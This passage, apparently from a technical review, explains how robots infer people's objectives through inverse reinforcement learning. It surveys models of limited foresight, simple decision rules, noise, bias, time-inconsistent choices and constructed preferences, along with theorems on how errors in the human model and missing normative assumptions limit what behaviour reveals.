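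The evidence from people therefore covers the theory of attention but not this way of inferring biases from behaviour. The method also assumes that the robot already knows the driver's objective and that the driver keeps the same objects in mind throughout. Learning both the objective and the biases is harder.

### Limited foresight

Standard IRL also assumes that people plan all the way to the end of a task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume instead that people look only h steps ahead, and that h changes with the situation. Their method learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps:

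reward counted by the policy with foresight h = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)

Each policy uses a rough learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network looks at the current state s and decides how much weight each policy should get:

P(action | s) = sum over all h of P(h | s) × P(action | s, h)

Kim and colleagues tested this on people playing two simulators in real time. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched the person's actual move in episodes kept out of training.

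| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight that varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement on the road crossing came from limiting foresight, whereas most of the improvement on the highway came from letting foresight vary. Behaviour cloning predicted single moves best, but when the methods played whole episodes, the variable-foresight method's success rates were slightly closer to people's.

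Although the model with variable foresight made better predictions, it inferred rewards similar to those from standard IRL, with correlations of about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely. On this evidence, the model is more useful for predicting a user's next move than for working out her objective. It also isn't yet a reliable way to tell users apart, because on the highway its estimate of how much a person's foresight changed near other cars varied a lot between training runs.

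### Cut-offs and simple rules

People often simplify a decision before they make it. Suppose a cook considers only weeknight dishes that take under half an hour, but doesn't care whether they take 10 minutes or 25. She picks a 25-minute curry over a 35-minute stew. A robot that assumes she adds up weighted scores for each dish's features may conclude that every minute matters to her and suggest plain toast because it is quicker.

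Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules. It first applies an editing rule h to each fact about an option, then adds up the results and compares the totals. For two options x and y,

P(choosing x over y) = σ(sum over all facts i of [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)])

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. The formula is ordinary weighted scoring if each h is a straight line, while an h that is a step acts as a cut-off. With the usual choice of σ, the formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, applied to edited values. The editing rule for one fact can also depend on another fact.

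The researchers tested the model on 55 people who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. For one participant, the model learned that having any dependants counted strongly in a patient's favour, but that having two rather than one made little difference. Extra years of life mattered to this person only if the patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78 per cent of the participant's choices, compared with 76 per cent for weighted scoring.

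Across all participants, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The new model's accuracy was 90 per cent in both of the studies that supplied the data, while weighted scoring reached 90 per cent in one and 89 per cent in the other. For simulated decision-makers designed to use cut-offs, the new model was 89 per cent accurate and weighted scoring 85 per cent, and the new model recovered the cut-offs. Accuracy alone cannot show which process the real participants used, and the best evidence for cut-offs still comes from interviews. The difference could still matter in a robot, because two models that make the same predictions about past choices can make different predictions about a new one, as with the curry and the toast. Nobody has yet tested this model in a robot.

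### How people read a robot

In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning. An observer assumes that others act sensibly, given their goals, and works backwards from their actions. The calculation is the same as the robot's belief update, but here it describes a person's reasoning. According to Ho and Griffiths, experiments have since confirmed several of the theory's predictions in adults, children and infants. When ten-month-olds see someone go to more trouble for one goal than another, they infer that she values it more. CLIPS, which uses inverse planning, agrees closely with its human judges, and this also fits the theory.

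A designer can use the theory to make a robot's motion readable, or "legible". Suppose a robot is reaching for the tomatoes, which are just to the right of the spinach. The quickest movement starts straight ahead. If the cook expects the robot to start that way 80 per cent of the time for either ingredient, she learns nothing from a straight start. But if she expects it to swing right 18 per cent of the time when reaching for the tomatoes and only 2 per cent of the time when reaching for the spinach, a swing to the right raises her belief that it is after the tomatoes from 50 to 90 per cent. The robot's hand travels a little further, but she knows sooner which ingredient to leave alone. This is the same trade-off that a pedagogic user makes, with the robot as the teacher. Ho and Griffiths cite work on robots that adjust their movements in this way so that people understand their goals faster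 and more reliably.

The calculation depends on what the cook expects of the robot, and her expectations may be wrong. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for signs of people's expectations in their movements. Someone who trusts a robot arm to stay over its box will walk close past it, while someone who doesn't will keep farther away. The robot can therefore treat a person's view of it as another unknown and use Bayes' rule to infer that view from how they move.

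In an online study, 102 people steered a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the character. The researchers told participants which of these to expect and checked that they had understood, so they knew what each person believed about the robot. Participants' moves gave some evidence of these beliefs, but the inferences were noisy.

What people think of a robot also affects the feedback they give it. In a study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people rewarded a beginner for a fairly good move but gave an expert little or no reward, or even a penalty, for the same one. A robot that added up its rewards in the usual way would misread this. The finding led to an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as a judgement of how a move compares with what the robot normally does:

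feedback ≈ (value of this action) − (expected value of the robot's current behaviour)

### Knowing when the model is failing

Whichever forward model a designer picks, some users will do things it doesn't cover. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave the robot a way to notice. They kept the Boltzmann rule but interpreted β differently. A low β usually means that the person is behaving erratically. In their system, it means that the robot's model is doing a bad job of explaining her. The robot doesn't fix β in advance but updates its belief about it after every step she takes, along with its belief about where she is going:

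new belief in β and goal ∝ P(step | β, goal) × old belief in β and goal

Suppose a robot predicts that a cook will walk to the fridge and is 90 per cent confident in its model of her. If the model is good, she will step towards the fridge 95 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions about 1.7 per cent of the time. If the model is useless, all four directions are equally likely. The robot's confidence falls to 38 per cent if she steps sideways, and to 4 per cent if she does so again. The robot then has to allow for her going almost anywhere, so it keeps its distance. If she goes back to walking as expected, its confidence recovers, helped by a rule that gradually discounts old observations.

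The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. They compared the updating robot with one whose confidence in its model was always high and one whose confidence was always low. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which came closer to people. When people headed for a destination that wasn't on the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

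The robot can infer from a low β that something is wrong, but not what. The cook may be avoiding a spill, looking for her phone or heading for a cupboard that isn't in the robot's model. If the task is to avoid a collision, caution is reasonable in all three cases. If the robot is trying to learn what she wants, it could treat a low β as a reason to ask her. But β can drop too late to help. If the unknown cupboard is behind the fridge, she will walk exactly as the robot expects until she passes the fridge, so its confidence will stay high until then.

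The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react to the robot. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster version on a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. This version simulates 8,192 copies of each person, each with its own goal and β, and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. The robot moved among people at up to 1.1 metres a second, but the experiment had no comparison robot, so it doesn't show how much the confidence estimate helped.

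With several people present, the cautious predictions of where they might move covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too hesitant. Lu and colleagues had to add the assumption that people standing still would not suddenly move fast. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for. There were some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's actual behavior.

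## Whether people are too noisy or inconsistent to learn from

Every human model leaves some behaviour unexplained. A better model might explain it, but it might also be that people are simply too noisy or inconsistent to learn from. That objection combines four different problems:

- **Random noise.** A cook who wants salad sometimes reaches for the wrong jar.
- **Systematic bias.** She always underestimates how long a stew takes, so she always starts it too late.
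- **Conflict over time.** In the morning she plans to make a salad, and in the evening she orders a pizza.
- **Changing or constructed preferences.** She has never tasted fennel and will find out whether she likes it by cooking it, or her answer depends on how the robot asks.

In the first two cases, the person has an objective and her behaviour is distorted evidence of it. When her choices conflict over time, the robot has more than one candidate for her objective. If she forms her preferences as she chooses, there may be no objective for the robot to find.

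### Random noise

Noise can tell a robot things that perfect behaviour would hide. Suppose the cook chooses between salad and soup every evening. If she is perfectly rational and prefers salad, she picks it every time, whether she likes it slightly more or far more. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the share p of evenings on which she picks salad shows how much more she likes it:

β × (value of salad − value of soup) = ln(p / (1 − p))

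The result is 1 if she picks salad 73 per cent of the time, and 2 if she picks it 88 per cent of the time.

The size of a preference matters when the robot has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose she picks salad over soup 73 per cent of the time, and soup over toast 88 per cent of the time. If toast counts as 0, soup is worth 2 and salad 3, in units of 1/β. The robot can make soup, or it can start a salad with lettuce that may have gone off. If the lettuce is bad, it will be too late to make soup and she will get toast. Salad is the better choice if the lettuce has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. The robot doesn't need to know β to work this out, because it cancels out. If she were perfectly rational, her choices would have revealed only the order of the three dishes, which is not enough to decide. The robot can also test its noise model by checking whether she picks salad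 over toast 95 per cent of the time, as the model predicts.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved an extreme version of this. In some choices between two actions, a perfectly rational person behaves the same way under every possible objective, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify her objective exactly, however many objectives are possible. The proof assumes that the robot knows those probabilities, but a real robot has to estimate them, which is slow. If the cook picks salad on 73 evenings out of 100, β times the difference in value could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5.

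The calculation also requires the right kind of noise. It works because a Boltzmann-rational person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the cook instead gets distracted one evening in ten and takes whatever is nearest, her mistakes are equally common whether her preference is weak or strong, so their frequency can't be used to infer how strong it is.

Some human behavior can look noisy because the robot lacks relevant information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but nobody recorded it, standard IRL will infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Similarly, a robot without a thermometer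 could mistake a cook who makes soup on cold days for an erratic one.

Their method first fits an ordinary reward function to the recorded data. It then holds that function fixed and finds the smallest adjustments, one set for each patient's treatment history, that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records are missing a lot of information, but the method cannot recover it. The method also assumes that the doctors are experts. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could read the same data as evidence that the doctors made mistakes.

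### Systematic bias

More data averages out random slips, but not a bias that always pushes the same way. To find out how much damage biases do, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation for a perfectly rational person:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′; θ) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. They simulated each bias by changing one part of the equation.

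| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise: the person doesn't always pick the best action |
| The probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism, or a false sense of how far her actions control events |
| The reward r | Distorted gains and losses, as in prospect theory |
| The sum of present and future reward | She cares about the best moment and not the total |
| The discount factor γ | Short-sightedness, in three versions |

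They then created 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Each of three states gave a reward of one of four sizes, making 64 possible objectives. A robot watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Its score, called log loss, was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true objective, so lower was better.

When the robot knew the person's exact bias, biased people were often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. With enough data, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality when the bias was set to its most informative strength. At 30 steps, fairly strong optimism was the most informative bias. Many biases made inference worse at extreme strengths.

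A driving simulation shows how a bias can help a robot learn what a person wants. The car had to merge into traffic, and the driver had one of four possible objectives, so a robot that learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her objective, so the robot's probability for the true objective stayed at 25 per cent. When she planned only three steps ahead, it rose to about 50 per cent (as a geometric mean). If this short-sighted driver cared enough about speed, she went off the road to overtake the car in front, and this bad driving revealed her objective.

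Teaching helps for the same reason, since the behaviour of a user who is teaching also varies more with her objective. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but a user who teaches could get a similar benefit without the mistakes that short-sightedness causes.

Treating every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with β fixed at 10, did far more harm than the biases themselves, and the robot could end up worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. In one grid world, a person who looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because the other one was beyond her horizon. The robot assumed she had considered both, so it concluded that the distant reward could not be much larger. A robot that starts with even odds between two objectives and ends up giving the true one a probability of 12 per cent has a log loss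 of 2.1, compared with 0.69 if it had learned nothing.

The robot did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right bias at the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better, whether the robot expected heavy discounting from someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead or expected a fixed planning horizon from someone who discounted heavily.

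All of these people were simulated, partly because researchers cannot assign a bias to a real person or look up their true objective. Real people also have several biases at once. The study therefore shows how valuable a roughly correct model of bias would be, but not whether psychologists can supply one for a given user.

A designer who cannot name the bias could instead assume a limit on how much it worsens performance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume several imperfect demonstrators who share an objective, and a known upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible performance. The robot discards any reward function under which someone would have done worse than her limit allows. Each new demonstrator can only narrow the remaining set. The paper proves that demonstrators who cover enough different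 situations can together identify the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if none of them comes close to it. But the limits have to be correct. If a designer believes that a cook wastes at most 5 per cent of her effort when she really wastes 20 per cent, the robot may discard the true objective.

### Choices that conflict over time

In standard models, each extra day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same factor. This is exponential discounting, and two future rewards never change places as they get closer. A good deal of research suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It gives a reward after a delay of t a weight of

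1 / (1 + kt)

where a higher k means less patience. With k = 1 and t in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone with k = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

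| Type of planner | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to her first plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Doesn't foresee that she will change her mind | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees it and plans around it | Goes home without buying |

A robot whose model includes these types can sometimes explain behaviour that would otherwise look random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a woman who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so if she had known about it and only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone there. Their model jointly infers preferences, beliefs, noise level and type of planner. If she knows about both shops, the model implies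 that she is either very erratic or a naive planner. A naive planner must like the café more than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnuts.

The model can infer a preference for the option a person chooses less often. In one test, someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A standard model infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split.

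The model's explanations also resembled people's. After seeing evidence that the diner preferred the café, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for what happened. Without that evidence, other participants more often suggested ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as "He did not know there was a closer location". The model also gave these explanations more weight. However, the diners were fictional, so the experiments compared the model with participants' judgements rather than with anyone's real preferences.

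Evans and colleagues also mention a person who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what she values. Their own model treats the café as the real preference because it measures preferences before discounting. This means deciding which of her conflicting wishes should count, and her behaviour alone cannot justify that decision. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser could usefully correct such inconsistencies, but an adviser would have to make the same decision.

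Skalse and Abate also found that, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how someone discounts, her behaviour does not reveal enough to work out what a person with the same rewards but a different way of discounting should do. Suppose the naive planner in the gym example instead enjoys buying memberships (a reward of 1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. The membership is still worth 1 to her when she buys it, and exercise is still worth −1 once she has it. A Boltzmann-rational naive planner would therefore behave identically under both sets of rewards. But a patient helper should encourage her to exercise under the original rewards and leave her alone under the new ones.

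This result applies to IRL used on its own. The robot could tell the two cases apart if it asked her why she joined, or saw whether she would take the benefit when it was free.

### People who are still learning what they like

A person's behaviour can also change because she is still learning what she wants. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a recommender that treats her first week's choices as her established taste will get her preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a robot can infer about such a person when she sees how rewarding each choice was but the robot sees only the choice.

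Their results depend on how she learns. In one model, her average loss from not knowing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The robot can then do almost as well as she does by predicting that she will want whatever she chose last. In a setting with a single repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But it may never learn more than her favourite. If she always watches thrillers, the robot can't tell, however long it watches, whether she loves thrillers and dislikes everything else or likes all genres equally.

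In the other model, she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates, which gradually approach the truth. She keeps choosing other options now and then, and the robot can recover the value of each one from how often she picks it:

value of an option − average value = (1/β) × (ln of its frequency − average of ln frequency)

This extends the calculation for salad and soup to any number of options. Early choices based on wrong estimates still distort the result, but they count for less as choices accumulate. If her average error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, the robot's falls almost as fast. But the robot must know β and see every option at least once, and rarely chosen options weaken the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need exact estimates of every value, which is a lot to expect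 of someone with limited time and attention.

### Whether there is a stable objective at all

All these replies assume that the person has a true objective, even if she acts on it badly or hasn't discovered it yet. Research on constructed preferences challenges this assumption. In a 1971 experiment, psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a lower chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price based on the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered considerably more.

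Bias is a weak explanation for results like these, because calling something a bias requires a true preference that the behaviour departs from. Choosing a bet and pricing it are both ordinary ways to express a preference, and when they disagree, nothing in the data shows which one is distorted. When asked what they want, people may work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than look up a stored ranking. In that case θ has no true value, and more data will only increase the robot's confidence in a result that depends on how it asks. The robot may also create the preferences it is meant to infer. If it offers salad first every evening and the cook gets used to saying yes, its model of her will become accurate because its own offers changed what she chooses.

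The objection goes to the foundations of CIRL, which takes for granted that θ exists before the first move and never changes.

Still, preferences that partly depend on how a question is asked can be stable in other respects. The students' prices followed an arbitrary number, but nearly all of them offered more for a computer keyboard than for a trackball. A cook who may have no settled view about fennel still won't want broken plates or a knife near her face, however she is asked. The objection is therefore strongest for close calls, unfamiliar options and exact trade-offs, where a wrong guess often does little harm. It is more worrying for unfamiliar decisions with high stakes, such as whether to accept a risky medical treatment.

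A robot could look for unsettled preferences by asking a person the same question in different ways. If her answers agree, the robot has some reason to treat them as evidence of an objective. If they don't, a better model of how she decides could predict her answer to each version, but the robot could not use it to determine which answer to act on.

### How accurate the human model has to be

Where there is an objective to find, the robot still has to infer it with an imperfect model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the objective. Their robot picks the θ under which its model makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person:

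D = sum over actions a of P(a | person) × ln(P(a | person) / P(a | model))

D is zero if the model is perfect. If a cook adds spinach 62 per cent of the time and the model predicts 88 per cent, D is 0.22.

One of their theorems is discouraging. For any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose objective the robot gets badly wrong. Suppose a robot learns how salty a cook likes her food from where she sets a dial between 0 and 1. She likes almost no salt, but she is oddly drawn to settings extremely close to 0.9. She seldom lands in that narrow range, so overall she behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. But if the robot's only observation is a setting of 0.9, it concludes that she likes salty food.

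The proof has to give the person a quirk at exactly the actions that the robot happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they proved a more encouraging theorem for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (average D)

The average is over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the probability of her behaviour falls as θ moves away from the best fit.

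Suppose the robot has plenty of data. It chooses the θ that fits the observations best, so the true θ fits them less well. The difference in average log-probability is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two. But even a perfect model would fit better than the true θ by only D, so c/2 times the squared distance is at most D. With c = 4 and D = 0.22, the error in θ is at most 0.33. Halving D lowers that limit to 0.23.

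The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the correct human model would recover a single, true θ from the data, whereas IRL usually leaves θ ambiguous. Both the person's behaviour and the model must also be strongly log-concave, which means the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere. This rules out an action that suits both low and high values of θ but not those in between, and the paper describes a simple grid world with such an action. Taken literally, it also rules out any action whose probability doesn't depend on θ, because the curve would be flat and c would be zero. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee when a cook chops tomatoes that both of her possible recipes need.

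Hong and colleagues conclude that under these assumptions, a better human model always gives a more accurate objective. The inequality shows only that a better model lowers the upper bound on the error, and the error itself can rise as long as it stays within that bound. Milli and Dragan's soup-and-salad example shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, since the model that predicted better was worse at identifying the dish.

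In each of their simulations, however, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the objective. The researchers simulated people who misjudged how their actions worked, both in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also simulated short-sighted people in the grid worlds and people still learning to play in Lunar Lander.

They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to copy them. The objective the robot had to infer was the horizontal position of the landing pad. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead a robot that assumed they were experts. The researchers started with a near-optimal model of the players and gradually mixed in more of the network. As they did so, the robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, and no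 small error in the model caused a sudden large error in the estimate.

This is evidence that real human errors can be less harmful than those in the discouraging theorem. But the robot learned from the network's behaviour, not directly from the players, and the network combined the behaviour of ten people. The models also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which is unusually convenient. A designer who adds biases to a model one at a time doesn't know which direction that is, and correcting one error may expose another.

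Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They reject the assumption that only one reward function fits the data, and they object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal without changing what anyone should do, while two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are numerically close but reward opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead count two reward functions as close if they rank policies similarly.

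By this measure, a wrong β does no harm when data is unlimited, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. The salad, soup and toast example worked without β for the same reason. With little data, a wrong β still matters, as in the soup-or-salad example.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward function gives the cook 900 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The robot discounts the penalty to 900, so the two cancel out, and it cannot learn from her behaviour whether they are part of her objective. If her real discount factor is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and the pair gives her a net loss of 10, which could outweigh everything she actually cares about. Skalse and Abate proved that however small the robot's error about the discount factor or about how actions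 change the world, it can end up with a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They also found that no human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards is robust to every small change in behaviour.

Hong and colleagues derived a limit on the harm from a wrong discount factor, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their formula guarantees only that D is below about 11, which is 50 times the value for the badly mispredicted spinach. The errors in their simulations were much smaller than the formula allows.

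The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong when the robot considers every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data identifies one. A designer can move towards the second situation by restricting the objectives that the robot considers. In ChefWorld, only the finished dish earns a reward, which rules out hidden rewards for entering the kitchen. The restriction works only if it still allows the user's real objective, and ChefWorld's would exclude that of a cook who also wants to use up the spinach before it wilts.

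## What no model of cognition can supply

So far, the robot has always started with some model of the human, right or wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that without one, the robot cannot work out both what a person wants and how she goes about getting it, however much of her behaviour it observes.

### One slice of cake

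Behaviour comes from two things together. One is the objective, R. The other is the planner, p, which turns an objective into behaviour and includes all of the person's errors and biases. If π stands for what she would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot has a person's complete policy, π, so it can already predict everything she does and would learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split π into a planner and an objective. But any objective fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the objective and produces π.

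A woman says she is on a diet, has salad for lunch and eats a slice of cake at four o'clock. The first three readings of her behavior in the table are degenerate, meaning that anyone who knows π can construct them mechanically, without understanding her.

| Reading | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a helpful robot does with the next cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every outcome scores 0 | Does the same things whatever her objective | Has no reason to do anything |
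| Greedy | To do exactly what she does: 1 point for salad at noon, 1 for cake at four | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Serves it at four |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid everything she does: −1 point for each of those actions | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keeps it from her, and the salad too |
| Lapse | To lose weight | Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Hides it |
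| Plain taste | To enjoy her food and sound disciplined | Plans sensibly | Serves it without comment |

All five predict the same salad, the same cake and the same remarks about the diet.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found in 2000. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the robot knows the person is Boltzmann-rational, and also knows her discount factor and the effects of her actions, her behaviour determines her rewards except for amounts that cancel out over time, like the hidden rewards for entering and leaving the kitchen. Watching her in kitchens that work differently can narrow down those amounts too. When her planner is unknown, watching her in more kitchens may not help, because a planner that ignores the objective can fit her behaviour in all of them.

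### How bad a wrong guess can be

A robot's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned under the person's real objective. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some objective it cannot rule out would make its regret at least half the largest possible.

To see why, take the objective R under which the gap between the best and worst possible results is largest, and call those results V_max and V_min. The robot's behaviour earns some amount V in between. Now compare R with −R, in which every score changes sign:

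regret under R = V_max − V

regret under −R = V − V_min

The robot's regret under a reward function and its regret under the negative of that function add up to V_max − V_min, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If the robot can't tell whether cake is worth 1 to the dieter and fruit −1, or the other way round, serving either one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no other method has a better worst case.

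The theorem treats every objective as possible, including the desire for a burnt dinner. A designer can dismiss that objective immediately, but not from behaviour alone, because whatever a cook does, some planner would make it consistent with wanting a burnt dinner.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

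If a planner and an objective fit the dieter, a few lines of code that apply the planner to the objective will turn them into a program for her behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. The degenerate pairs consist of that shortest program plus a line or two, such as "and she wants nothing". If her behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the extra lines take a hundred, the degenerate pairs are within a few hundred bits of the simplest possible explanation.

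Every explanation of a person's behaviour as rewards plus a planner also has an opposite that fits equally well, in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses them back. A woman who wants to lose weight but sometimes gives in to temptation can also be described as wanting to gain weight and usually choosing wrongly. The second description needs little more code than the first.

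The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument is not a pure proof. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading of the dieter takes a single character and every other reading takes millions. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that needs little code for basic operations such as applying a planner or picking the largest number in a list. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, though ordinary ones pass this test. An invented language wouldn't rescue the appeal to simplicity anyway, because its inventor would have to know in advance which reading was sensible.

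The claim that the sensible reading is longer than the degenerate ones is weaker, and the paper offers it as a conjecture. A sensible reading has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes it complicated, but a complicated reading can still be part of the shortest program. If the dieter's brain weighs something like goals against temptations, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain both. The degenerate readings would then be longer, but only by a few lines of code, and a small change to the programming language could reverse the result.

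Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent reading, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the objective to be equally complicated excludes all three degenerate readings, but not a mixture that treats the dieter as indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon.

### Perfect prediction and the missing judgement

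The theorem supports one part of the case for human models and undermines another. It proves that a designer must assume some link between behaviour and objective, and that no amount of data can replace that assumption. This establishes the weakest of the four meanings of "requires" beyond reasonable doubt. But even if psychologists could predict every choice that anyone makes, they would have π and still be unable to say whether the cake was a mistake.

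Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing element a normative assumption, a judgement about which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is error. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that factual statements alone never imply what ought to be.

Economists make such judgements routinely. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under high taxes. The researchers found that taxing new cars less and fuel more could leave most citizens better off. They needed only a model of what people buy to predict sales, but to conclude that people would be better off, they also had to assume that people buy the cars that suit them. If buyers tend to ignore future fuel costs, the same purchases could support a different conclusion.

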